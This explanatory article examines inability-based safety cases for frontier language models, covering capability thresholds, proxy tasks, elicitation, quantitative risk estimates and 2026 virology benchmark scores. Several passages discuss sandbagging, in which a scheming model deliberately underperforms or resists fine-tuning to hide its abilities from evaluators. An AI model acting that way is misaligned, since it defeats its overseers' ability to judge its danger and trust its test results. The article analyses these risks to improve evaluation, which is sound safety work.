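# Inability-based safety cases for frontier language models, and why they may stop being viable as dangerous capabilities approach thresholds

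## What a safety case is and what an inability argument claims

An inability-based safety case is an argument that an AI model is safe to release because it lacks the knowledge or skill to cause a catastrophe, whatever its users attempt. The argument concerns frontier language models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The harms at issue are mainly biological and chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI research that speeds up beyond anyone's ability to manage it. For several years, developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind relied on this reasoning when they released new models, usually without writing it out. The argument is easy to make about a weak model but becomes much harder as models grow more capable, and since 2024 researchers have warned that it would stop working.

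### Safety cases before AI

Safety cases come from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, where a single failure can kill many people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) follows the UK Ministry of Defence in defining a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. It divides a safety case into four parts. The objectives state how safe the system must be. The arguments explain why the system meets those objectives, and the evidence, such as test results, supports the arguments. The scope sets the conditions under which the case holds, so a case for driving a vehicle on public roads does not cover driving it on rough ground.

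Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport used to show that a product was safe by building it to specified design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of their own systems as a whole. Safety cases grew out of this criticism. They put the burden of proof on the developer, because the reviewer presumes that the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise. Typically the developer writes the case, an independent party reviews it, and a board or regulator then decides whether the system goes ahead. Carmakers, railways, armed forces and healthcare providers now use safety cases too, according to *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, published in November 2024 by the British government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute).

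Safety cases have spread widely, and most practitioners consider them effective, but there is little empirical evidence that they work. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge critics who think that safety cases give false assurance, since an adequate one is very hard to write and review. AI developers benefit from the format mostly because it exposes weak reasoning to other people.

Interest in using safety cases for AI rose quickly in 2024. In March, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) set out a general framework for justifying the safety of advanced AI. Google DeepMind proposed to write safety cases for its future systems, and Anthropic drew on safety-case methods when it revised its own policy in October. In November the institute released its template, which it developed with the Centre for the Governance of AI, the research organisation behind the paper by Buhl and colleagues.

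That paper sketches what a safety case for a language model might contain. The imaginary system has a trillion parameters and is open to anyone with a free online account. Its developer must show that the yearly chance of the model causing an event with a thousand or more deaths is below one in ten million, by arguing that the model is too weak to cause serious harm even if it tried. The case allows for a year's expected improvement in the prompts and software that people wrap around the model, and for a certain amount of further training. Once progress exceeds those allowances, the case expires and the developer has to write a new one. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration, and it is hard to see what test of a language model could support a figure that small.

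### Four kinds of argument

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments that a developer might put into a safety case into four kinds:

- Inability: the AI systems could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- Control: the AI systems could not cause a catastrophe given the measures that restrict them.
- Trustworthiness: the AI systems could cause great harm but reliably behave as their developers intend.
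- Deference: AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers judge the AI systems to be safe.

They expect developers to rely on the four in roughly this order as AI becomes more powerful.

A developer who makes an inability argument claims that the model could not cause unacceptable harm even with every safeguard removed. Clymer and colleagues imagine the model running on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power, or with its parameters published for anyone to download and alter. If the claim is true, users who talk the model out of its refusals and thieves who copy it gain nothing dangerous. But the developer has to show, from a finite number of tests, that no strategy any user might try would make the model cause unacceptable harm.

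For misuse risks, the main alternative to an inability argument is a safeguards argument. The developer accepts that the model may be capable of harm but claims that the protections around it keep people from misusing it. The AI Security Institute expects that a safeguards argument will usually still need some claim about what the model cannot do, for instance that it is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally, with no malicious user involved.

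### Capability thresholds

To argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous, a developer first has to set a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which it holds that a model needs stronger protections. The developer rules out a threshold when it concludes from the evidence that a model is below it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025 and that nine of the policies contained thresholds. The most common concerns were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

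Developers state many of these thresholds in terms of uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with ordinary resources such as the internet. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the two levels the company uses. A model at High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing it. A model at Critical capability could open unprecedented pathways to severe harm, so OpenAI also requires safeguards during development.

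Three documents hold the current thresholds of the leading developers. They are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force in its present version since July; OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025; and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which governs the models of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. OpenAI also gave a plain-language account of its Critical level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a post of September 2026 about a new model. In shortened wording, the levels are these:

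| Field | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, known weapons with catastrophic potential. CB-2: replaces the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need for novel weapons. | High: gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create known threats. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or carries out the whole production process without human intervention. | Gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale. |
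| Cyberattack | No threshold. | High: significantly increases existing risks. Critical: given suitable tools and access, discovers and exploits unknown flaws in many strongly defended systems with no step-by-step human direction. | Gives enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. |
| AI research | Could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles its pace for reasons probably tied to automation. | High and Critical levels for AI self-improvement, on the same general pattern. | Acceleration: use of the model has sped up AI progress well beyond historical rates. Automation: can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost. |

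OpenAI's column may change soon. In August 2026, the company announced that it was rewriting its framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). One reason was its unreleased model Astra. OpenAI at first said that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and on 1 September it concluded that the model had crossed the existing Critical threshold.

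The table's entries look more exact than they are, because someone has to judge which test scores count as "meaningful" or "severe". Developers also measure uplift against different baselines. For biology and chemistry, OpenAI compares a novice using the model with one who has the tools available in 2021, according to METR. Google compares against a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. All three baselines are in the past, so a model that adds little to last year's models may still count as giving a great deal of uplift.

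### Proxy tasks and elicitation

No developer can test directly whether a model would help someone start an epidemic, so evaluators use proxy tasks, which are safe, testable substitutes for dangerous tasks. The AI Security Institute built its template around cyberattacks and chose capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The institute reasons that if a model cannot do the easiest risky tasks, it very probably cannot do the harder ones, so evaluators can concentrate on the easiest. Some proxy tasks run automatically, while others are uplift studies, in which researchers compare how well people perform with and without the model's help.

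A model's failure on a proxy task is informative only if the evaluators tried hard enough to make it succeed. Trying to draw out a model's full ability in a test is called elicitation, and it can involve better prompting, tools, a larger computing budget or further training. In 2024 Clymer and colleagues treated supervised fine-tuning as the gold standard. Evaluators train the model on human demonstrations of the task and then test it again. If it still fails, they have strong evidence that it cannot do the task, at least by the methods demonstrated, though users may find a method that no demonstrator thought of.

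### A low score as a reason to release

Google explicitly states the inference from tests to release in its current policy. It considers a model that has reached none of the policy's capability levels acceptable to deploy "because it should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to the harms in question. More often, this inference has gone unstated. The AI Security Institute calls inability the implicit argument behind any use of capability tests to show that a system is safe, and presents its template as a way to make that argument explicit so that people can see exactly what they disagree about.

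Suppose a developer gives a new model a biology quiz and the model does badly. A model that cannot answer such questions could hardly guide a novice through making a pathogen, so the developer sees no biological reason to hold it back. The developer has used the low score in place of a written safety case. In Transformer's early 2025 article *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, METR researcher Lawrence Chan described AI companies as relying implicitly on low scores.

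A low score on the quiz can reassure a developer that a model is safe. A high score takes away that argument for safety without proving that the model is dangerous, because it may still be useless to someone working in a laboratory. By early 2025, developers were already facing this problem. Transformer gave the example of Lab-Bench, a set of biology tests released in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on the part that asks for corrections to faulty laboratory instructions, against about 79% for human experts with internet access. A developer could no longer use that part of Lab-Bench to show that its best model was clearly worse than an expert.

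In November 2024, the AI Security Institute wrote that it considered its inability argument template a good argument for systems of low enough ability, but that "our confidence in this inability argument should decrease" as test results approach a threshold. Evaluators become less sure that their tests capture the real danger and that the threshold is in the right place. They also have to account for sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance on a test. Doubts of this size would not change the decision for a model far below the threshold.

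Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told Transformer in early 2025 that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". According to the article, he meant that models would by then actually be able to take dangerous actions. That is a stronger claim than the institute's, because an inability argument can also fail for a harmless model if it scores so well that nobody can show it is harmless. Developers set thresholds separately for each field, so a developer that can no longer make the argument for biology may still be able to make it for AI research.

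The prediction was more troubling because developers had no replacement available. Chan told Transformer that the field was "not at all" ready. Tests of whether safeguards stop a capable model from causing harm were rudimentary, and evaluators had no common standard for them. Geoffrey Irving, research director of the UK institute, had written in August 2024 that nobody could yet build a full safety case for models significantly more advanced than those that existed then.

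## Why the argument loses strength near a threshold

A low test score is evidence of safety only if several other claims are also true. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind the AI Security Institute's template, sets out those claims for cyberattacks. It starts from the claim that releasing a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and works down to the model's score on a particular test. Some steps split a claim into smaller ones that together cover it. Others replace an untestable claim with a testable one, so that "the model is bad at finding security flaws" becomes "the model failed our flaw-finding exercises". Each replacement assumes that the two claims are close enough for the second to support the first, and most of the argument's problems near a threshold come from those assumptions.

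### The cyber template, step by step

The top-level objective is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues leave "unacceptable" as a matter of judgement, because they think nobody can yet reliably check an AI system against a numerical limit on risk. They divide cyber risk into conventional attacks, which resemble past ones, and novel attacks. They offer no test for novel attacks and instead rely on the developer to watch for them after release, revise the safety case if they appear, and keep an emergency procedure for taking the model offline. This part of the case is a promise to react in time, so it is hardly an inability argument. It also fails for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies.

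For conventional attacks, the developer next lists risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the template's main example, a technical non-expert uses the language model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The language model gives dangerous uplift if it lets this person perform as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier up.

The developer has to test at least the easiest risk models, meaning those that demand the least skill. If a language model cannot help even with these, the developer does not need to test harder ones, which saves a great deal of work while models are weak. But even the easiest risk models on the list are unacceptable, so once a language model can carry them out, the argument fails even if the model still cannot carry out harder attacks.

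The shortcut also assumes that tasks that are easy for people are also easy for models. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give reasons to doubt this in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They argue that abilities need not appear in a predictable order, and that a language model also trained on genetic data might identify biological threats that human experts miss.

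The developer then chooses proxy tasks for each risk model. The template uses two sets of capture-the-flag exercises, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. Each set needs a pass mark that corresponds to real usefulness, so evaluators should measure how well non-experts and apprentices do on the same exercises using only internet search. Experts can estimate these baselines instead, but experiments are better, even though study volunteers don't have a criminal's motives or constraints.

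Besides automated tests and uplift studies, evaluators can let a person give the model hints as it works. Goemans and colleagues want automated tests as well as human trials, because a skilled attacker could build an automated agent around the model that does better than a person typing questions to the model.

The argument rests on the result that the model did not score above the apprentice baseline. An independent reviewer checks this result for errors, and the evaluators document how hard they tried to make the model succeed. To account for the most sophisticated attackers, the evaluators should keep improving their prompts, tools and training until further effort brings little gain.

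The paper also lists eight "defeaters", which are specific ways in which the argument could fail.

| Part of the argument | How it could fail | Remedy suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Novel attacks | Harm comes faster than monitoring can catch it. | Left to a full safety case. |
| Novel attacks | The developer has strong incentives not to shut the model down. | Left to a full safety case. |
| Risk models | Governments keep some methods of attack secret. | Work with national cybersecurity authorities. |
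| Proxy tasks | Evaluators under commercial pressure pick tasks the model does badly on. | Outside validation, or a common standard for tasks. |
| Proxy tasks | Combined scores miss abilities that arise when skills interact. | Outside validation, or a common standard for tasks. |
| Elicitation | Users find improvements and keep them private. | Set thresholds conservatively. |
| Elicitation | Attackers such as states have better training data than the evaluators. | Set thresholds conservatively. |
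| Elicitation | A scheming model resists fine-tuning and hides its ability. | Watch for sudden jumps in ability between models. |

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how likely each of the eight defeaters was to hold by asking 50 copies of a small OpenAI model to play experts such as economists and policy analysts. The simulated experts gave seven of the defeaters probabilities between 62% and 73%, and gave the eighth, a scheming model, 19%. Answers from role-playing chatbots are weak evidence. The researchers also expected that more work on a real safety case would remove or reduce most of the defeaters.

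### Six premises that all have to hold

Clymer and colleagues had set out the general form of an inability argument eight months before the cyber template. It has six premises:

1. Testers have identified the strategies that users, or the AI system itself, could follow to cause unacceptable harm.
2. The testers have designed proxy tasks such that a system that fails them could not carry out those strategies.
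3. The system fails the tasks even after fine-tuning on them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has.
5. The system will go on failing throughout its deployment, whatever it learns and however people modify it.
6. The testers are good enough at finding harmful strategies to compete with users and with the system itself.

Only the third premise is a test result. The fourth can be false if the training run goes wrong, if the demonstrations are too few or too alike, or if an advanced model resists the training. Clymer and colleagues wrote in 2024 that researchers did not have a good understanding of when fine-tuning works as a test. The sixth premise is hard to defend because users keep building better software around models, and the testers will not find the best version first. Goemans and colleagues treat the first four premises in detail but deal with the last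 two largely by having the developer watch for new attacks and techniques.

If a developer is 90% sure of each of the six premises, and the premises are independent, the chance that all six hold is 0.9^6, or about 53%. Barrett and colleagues found the same problem in a small part of the cyber template. That part had seven components, and a developer would need to be 99.3% confident in each one to be 95% confident in the whole. They doubted that anyone could be that confident in claims about the future, such as that executives would take a profitable model offline within a day.

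The 53% figure assumes that the premises are independent, which is unlikely to be exactly true. A careful team will probably do well on several premises at once, and a careless team will probably do badly on several. Without the assumption, the joint figure could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. This figure is the chance that the argument is sound, not the chance that the model is safe. OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, for example, would be harmless even if its testers had chosen useless tasks. When a model is far below the threshold, one or two premises can fail without changing the conclusion, but a model just below it may be safe only if every premise is right.

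### Three doubts that grow with ability

The AI Security Institute's doubts about tests, thresholds and sandbagging grow for different reasons as a model approaches a dangerous capability. When a model fails almost every task, the evaluators' choice of tasks hardly matters, but if it passes some and fails others, that choice could determine whether it reaches the pass mark. Such a model may also be close to acquiring the skills it lacks. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model with part of each necessary skill might learn the rest from material a user provides.

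A model could also be dangerous while scoring below the threshold. In the cyber template, the threshold depends on how well apprentices do in an experiment, or on how well experts think they would do. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that the template measures only whether attackers become more skilled, and not whether a model could let attackers of the same skill strike more often or on a larger scale.

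In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that current models could sandbag. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) reports that experimenters have since trained models to imitate a weaker model's scores. Without such training, a model would have to recognise a test and know which answers would look weak enough, so sandbagging becomes a greater concern as general ability increases. A large gap between score and threshold offers less protection against sandbagging, because a model that can fake a score can fake a very low one.

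### A worked example

An invented test shows how quickly these doubts come to matter. Experts set the danger line at 80 points. The test's random error has a standard deviation of 10 points, and better elicitation would add 5 points to any score. The best estimate of the model's true ability is therefore its score plus 5. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the evaluators have no other information about the model, the chance that it is over the line is

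P = 1 − Φ((75 − score) / 10)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The last column of the table assumes that the experts are also unsure of the line itself, with a standard deviation of another 10 points.

| Score | Distance from the line after adding 5 | Chance of being over a known line | Chance of being over an uncertain line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 35 points | 0.02% | 0.7% |
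| 60 | 15 points | 7% | 14% |
| 75 | 0 points | 50% | 50% |

A model that scores 75 points passes because its score is below the danger threshold, yet it is as likely as not to be dangerous. The test is as good and the evaluators are as careful as at 40 points, but the same error is now large compared with the remaining gap between the score and the threshold.

A developer that tolerates a 1% chance of being wrong needs a gap of 2.33 standard deviations between the model's score and the line. If the line is known exactly, the model has to score below about 52. If the line is uncertain too, the two errors combine to a standard deviation of about 14 points (the square root of 10² + 10²), and the highest acceptable score falls to about 42.

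Possible sandbagging can weaken the argument even when a model scores well below the threshold. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the model is hiding 40 points of ability. A model that scores 40 then has a 1.4% chance of being over the known threshold, instead of 0.02%, and nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility of deception.

### Whether tests can set an upper limit

The example assumes that evaluators know how much better elicitation would add to a model's score. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators don't know this, so tests can show that a model has a capability but never that it lacks one. Their main illustration is CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tasks on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one common type of software flaw. When a project called Naptime gave the same model better supporting software, the model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100%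 when allowed several. On the example's invented scale, the same 66-point gain would raise a model's score from a reassuring 20 to 86.

This result comes from one benchmark and an old model, and the jump may reflect the first testers' effort as much as the limits of testing. But evaluators who stop early do not know which applies to them. By October 2026, *What Lies Beyond Perception* had called it "a commonplace" that tests give only a lower bound on ability.

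A model's failure on tests cannot prove that it lacks an ability, as with any search that finds nothing. But failed tests are still evidence, and we can be confident without proof that GPT-2 could not guide a major cyberattack. Barnett and Thiergart go too far, at least for models that weak, when they write that tests give no strong evidence that an ability is missing. They are much closer to right near a threshold, where a modest mistake about how much ability the tests elicited is enough to reverse the conclusion about whether the model is below it.

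They also concede that when the worry is human misuse, as with weapons and cyberattacks, evaluators only have to find what attackers could find, not everything a model could ever do. Evaluators can have real advantages here, such as versions of the model without safety training and permission to fine-tune it for dangerous tasks. Many company thresholds concern novices, whom a professional team should be able to outdo. The advantage is doubtful against states, and it mostly disappears if someone steals the model or the developer publishes its parameters. Barnett and Thiergart thought the evaluations of 2024 were too weak for evaluators to claim this advantage in any case.

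Researchers have since suggested ways to measure closer to the limit of what a model can do. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) favours a few long, realistic tasks, in which a person steps in when the model meets an irrelevant obstacle such as a failed server. It warns that ordinary benchmarks can also overstate ability, because they resemble the tasks on which developers train their models and leave out much of the mess of real work. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) asks developers to publish their results as lower bounds, with the test conditions, so that others can see what was not tested.

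### What a safety margin costs

The natural reply is to set the threshold well below the point of real danger. Goemans and colleagues rely on this gap to cover improvements that users make privately and attackers who have better data. Clymer and colleagues call it a margin of safety and suggest measuring it with easier versions of the dangerous task, so that evaluators can see how difficult a version the model can complete. They rate capability tests as strong evidence when the margin is large enough.

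In the invented example, the developer applies the margin by treating 52 or 42 as the limit instead of 80. A model whose true ability is 60, 20 points short of danger, will score about 55 on average. It fails the developer's rule about three times in five with a limit of 52, and about nine times in ten with a limit of 42. When it fails, the developer has to delay a harmless model or add protections that hinder legitimate users, including biologists and security researchers.

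A margin also makes the argument fail sooner. If each new model scores 10 points higher than the last, lowering the limit from 80 to 52 means that models reach it about three generations earlier. Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments "weak" for very powerful systems because an AI that could do half of all mental work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. And a margin helps only with dangers that the test measures, so it doesn't reduce the risk from a way of causing harm that the testers missed.

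Conservative thresholds repair the argument as long as the best models stay below them. But they also cause false alarms and delays, which hurt the developer most when competitors are releasing stronger models. The developer then also has the most reason to decide that the safety margin was too cautious.

### Criticism from safety engineers

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who specialize in safety cases for older industries, found a flaw in the cyber template. It links the claim that a model poses no risk of novel attacks directly to evidence, without explaining why the evidence supports the claim. A developer could add the missing reasoning, but it would still be hard to believe, because the plans for monitoring and shutdown that the template uses as evidence do not show that a model is incapable of such attacks.

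Feakins and colleagues argue more broadly that AI safety cases start too late. In aerospace, engineers base the case for an aircraft's safety on the decisions they made throughout its design, and test flights are only one part of the evidence. AI researchers mostly test a finished model and argue that it is safe because they found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues warn that this can turn into "paper safety", where a safety case is written merely to approve a decision already made.

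The comparison is fair to inability arguments, which rest on little besides failed attempts to find danger. It also sets a standard that AI developers cannot yet meet, because they find out what a language model can do mostly by testing it, while an engine's designers can calculate much of what it will do before they build it. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many of their field's quantitative methods to work poorly on such systems. For biological and chemical weapons, they would instead use an approach that is no longer an inability argument, in which the developer reduces the danger at every stage, from training data to monitoring after release, and makes a named person responsible for accepting the risk that remains.

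A second criticism is that the people who sign the decision may not understand the safety case behind it. Writing a good safety case used to show that the people who wrote it understood their system. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue that this link is weakening, because companies work under time pressure and AI can now write documents that only look coherent. They want decision-makers to state what they do and do not understand, and to show that they can explain the case, use it to make predictions and challenge it. They tried the method on a fictional robotics company but have not yet checked whether their proposed tests measure understanding. Poor understanding is a particular problem near a threshold, where the whole decision may depend on one judgement about elicitation several layers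 down in the case.

Outside reviewers can look for such judgements. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how one team did this for Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme against its developers. The reviewers first read the case separately and noted their concerns. They then checked its logic, searched for counterclaims and weighed the evidence about the model's stealth and situational awareness.

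### From test results to estimates of risk

A threshold would be easier to place if evaluators knew how much harm to expect from a given test result. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, tries to estimate this for one scenario, in which an individual or very small group engineers a virus and causes an epidemic. The six quantities in his model are the number of people with a given level of training, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the chance that someone or something would stop them, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that a release would spread, and the number of people who would then die.

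Suppose a trial finds that an AI system raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and that it also helps them write workable attack plans. Righetti estimates that, without safeguards, the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year.

The estimate is very uncertain. His 90% range for the yearly chance is 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI system and 0.15% to 13% with it, so the two ranges overlap. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the work, and their median estimates rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. They had already read a draft of his reasoning, so their agreement is weaker evidence. Their uncertainty grew from about a factor of ten for the number of capable people to a hundred for the chance of an epidemic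 and a thousand for expected deaths.

Even so, the method gives developers more to debate than the meaning of "significant" uplift. It also shows how demanding a strict limit on risk would be. If risk rose in proportion to the share of graduates helped, Righetti's central figures imply that a model could help only about one graduate in a million and stay within Buhl and colleagues' annual risk limit of one in ten million, an effect too small for any trial to detect.

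Capability tests also miss part of what drives the estimate. In Righetti's model, expected deaths rise much faster when people become both more able and more willing to attack than when only one of these changes. A language model that makes an attack look achievable might encourage more people to try, and a test of its biological knowledge would not measure that effect.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies a six-step method to AI-assisted cyberattacks and points out that a capability of little concern by itself may become dangerous when combined with another. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers still have little guidance on how to use test results in risk models. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026) describes methods for connecting capabilities to harm as "a critical need".

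## Results from knowledge tests and automated tasks

Much of the published evidence on whether models could help make biological weapons comes from tests without human participants. Some are quizzes about laboratory work, and others are longer tasks that a model completes with tools. By 2026, leading models had reached or exceeded the marks set for nearly all of these tests.

### What the tests measure

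LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, tests everyday biology research skills. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) lists these as finding information in papers, reading figures and tables, spotting errors in laboratory procedures, searching databases and working with DNA sequences. The questions are multiple-choice, which makes grading easy but some tasks unrealistic. For example, a model might receive a single figure instead of having to find it in a paper.

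LAB-Bench's human baseline is the score of biologists who answered the same kind of question. *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, published by AI Frontiers, reports that OpenAI's o3 had reached 78% by 2025 on the part about faulty procedures, just short of the experts' 79%. LAB-Bench has no questions about weapons as such, but it matters to a safety argument because someone who lacked the skills it tests would struggle to make a weapon.

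The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is more specialised. SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention organisation, built it to measure how well a model can give the help a virologist would normally get from an experienced colleague when an experiment goes wrong. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts then reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. SecureBio also left out a small amount of material it considered too hazardous.

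To set the baseline, SecureBio gave virologists only questions in their stated specialities. They averaged 22.1%. Strict scoring helps explain this low average. In the version Anthropic uses, each question has several statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. If a question has six statements, a virologist who judges each one correctly 78% of the time, independently of the others, will get the whole question right only about 22% of the time (0.78^6 ≈ 0.22).

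The answer key also reflects what several virologists agreed on, and SecureBio concluded that individual experts identify that consensus less well than it had expected. A model that beats them is good at reproducing the field's pooled opinion, which is useful to someone with a failed experiment but does not by itself make the model a better virologist.

Anthropic's long-form virology tasks, developed with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science, test whether a model can combine such knowledge. In each of the two tasks, a model with access to tools plans how to obtain a virus and writes the laboratory protocols. It gets a score between 0 and 1, and Anthropic has usually reported the best of five attempts. Under the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published with the model in February 2026, a score below 0.5 counts towards ruling out the ability to give significant help to people with basic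 technical training. A score above 0.8 counts towards concluding that the model has this ability, and anything in between calls for more testing. Anthropic states both thresholds as absolute scores, not relative to human performance.

None of these baselines is an ideal threshold for judging whether a model helps novices. A model could greatly help a beginner well before it matches a specialist, so a developer that waits for a model to reach the expert baseline may act too late.

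### The scores in February 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) compares models under the company's enhanced protections, ASL-3, with weaker models under its baseline protections, ASL-2. The first group included Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, and the most capable model in the second group was Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic was still making an inability argument for the second group. It described fewer protections for these models because it believed that "catastrophic risk is low due to limited capabilities".

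Several scores in the comparison come from other models. Anthropic reported the highest score it had when another model had done better or when it had not run a test on the model in question. The table lists these other models.

| Test | Mark to beat | Opus 4.6 (ASL-3) | Sonnet 4 (ASL-2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 0.221, the expert average | 0.483 | 0.397 (Sonnet 3.7) |
| Long-form virology, task 1 | 0.8 | 0.89 (Sonnet 4.5) | 0.76 (Haiku 4.5) |
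| Long-form virology, task 2 | 0.8 | 0.912 | 0.635 |
| LAB-Bench, four parts | Human baseline | Above it on all four | Just below it on three, far below it on reading figures |

A few of these entries are doubtful. The system card lists scores on the second virology task of 0.9 for Opus 4.6 and 0.912 for its predecessor, Opus 4.5, so the table probably contains another substitution that Anthropic did not note. The system card also attributes the 0.397 on the VCT to Sonnet 4.5, which had ASL-3 protections, and not to Sonnet 3.7. The system card's list of weapons-related tests for Opus 4.6 leaves out tests that had stopped being informative with Opus 4.5, and LAB-Bench is not on the list, so the result on all four parts may describe an earlier model. These doubts don't change whether the stronger group falls above or below a mark, except on the first virology task, where Opus 4.6 itself scored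 0.79.

The weaker group's scores matter more to the inability argument, and they give it little support. On the long-form tasks, 0.76 and 0.635 both fall in the middle zone, which is too high to rule out the ability. Anthropic also notes that all its models exceed the expert baseline on the VCT, and it now reports that score only to show the trend. LAB-Bench was the only test on which the weaker models still scored below human experts, mostly by a small margin.

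So Anthropic could not have shown from these tests alone that its ASL-2 models were too weak to be dangerous. It relied on other evidence, including trials with people. These trials are expensive, and Anthropic reserves them for models below the frontier, where it is harder to decide which protections a model needs. For its strongest models, it instead compares automated scores with those of earlier models that already had ASL-3 protections.

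### Later models in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic released a more capable line of models called Mythos. The system cards for Mythos Preview (April), Mythos 5 (June) and Mythos 5.1 (September) report the same tests, and the card for Opus 4.6 gives the earlier scores.

| Model | VCT | Long-form task 1 | Long-form task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 0.397 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Opus 4.5 (2025) | 0.477 | 0.845 | 0.912 |
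| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 0.483 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Mythos Preview (April) | 0.574 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Mythos 5 (June) | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

Scores on the long-form tasks no longer rank these models in a sensible order. Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model in the table, has the best score on the first task. Mythos 5 fell below the 0.8 line on that task, only one point above the small ASL-2 model Haiku 4.5. Anthropic explains that Mythos 5 wrote shorter answers and often skipped small steps that the scoring rubric credits, and it did not believe the model had lost any relevant ability. This explanation is plausible, but it also means that a model can fall below the line because of its writing style. A developer that wanted to show its model was weak would have had much less reason to look for such an explanation.

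Scores on the VCT rose until April and have hardly moved since. Anthropic updated the test's software before running it on Mythos 5.1, and the update reversed the order of two other models. Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old version, compared with 0.55 and 0.59 on the new one. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful.

It isn't clear why progress on the VCT slowed just below 0.6. The remaining questions may be hard, or some answers in the key may be wrong. SecureBio had already found a few cases in which AI models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers, and it asked how to measure progress once expert knowledge "stops being a reliable yardstick".

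Models still do badly on one automated test in Anthropic's set, which measures whether a model can design DNA that gets past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Mythos 5 succeeded in two of ten cases, and Mythos 5.1 in one. Anthropic does not trust this test, which would otherwise be the obvious basis for an inability argument. The scoring may reject designs that would work and accept designs that would not, and Anthropic plans to stop using the test. Between June and September, it also raised the criterion for "high concern" from success against every screening method in a single case to success in all ten cases.

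### Open-weight models

Models that anyone can download now outscore experts too. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compared Beam, the company's first open-weight model, with twelve others on tests from SecureBio. One was a revised VCT, from which Reflection AI used only the 107 questions without images. Experts scored 21.1% on these questions, Beam scored 52%, and the best model, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%. These results are not directly comparable with Anthropic's because the questions differ.

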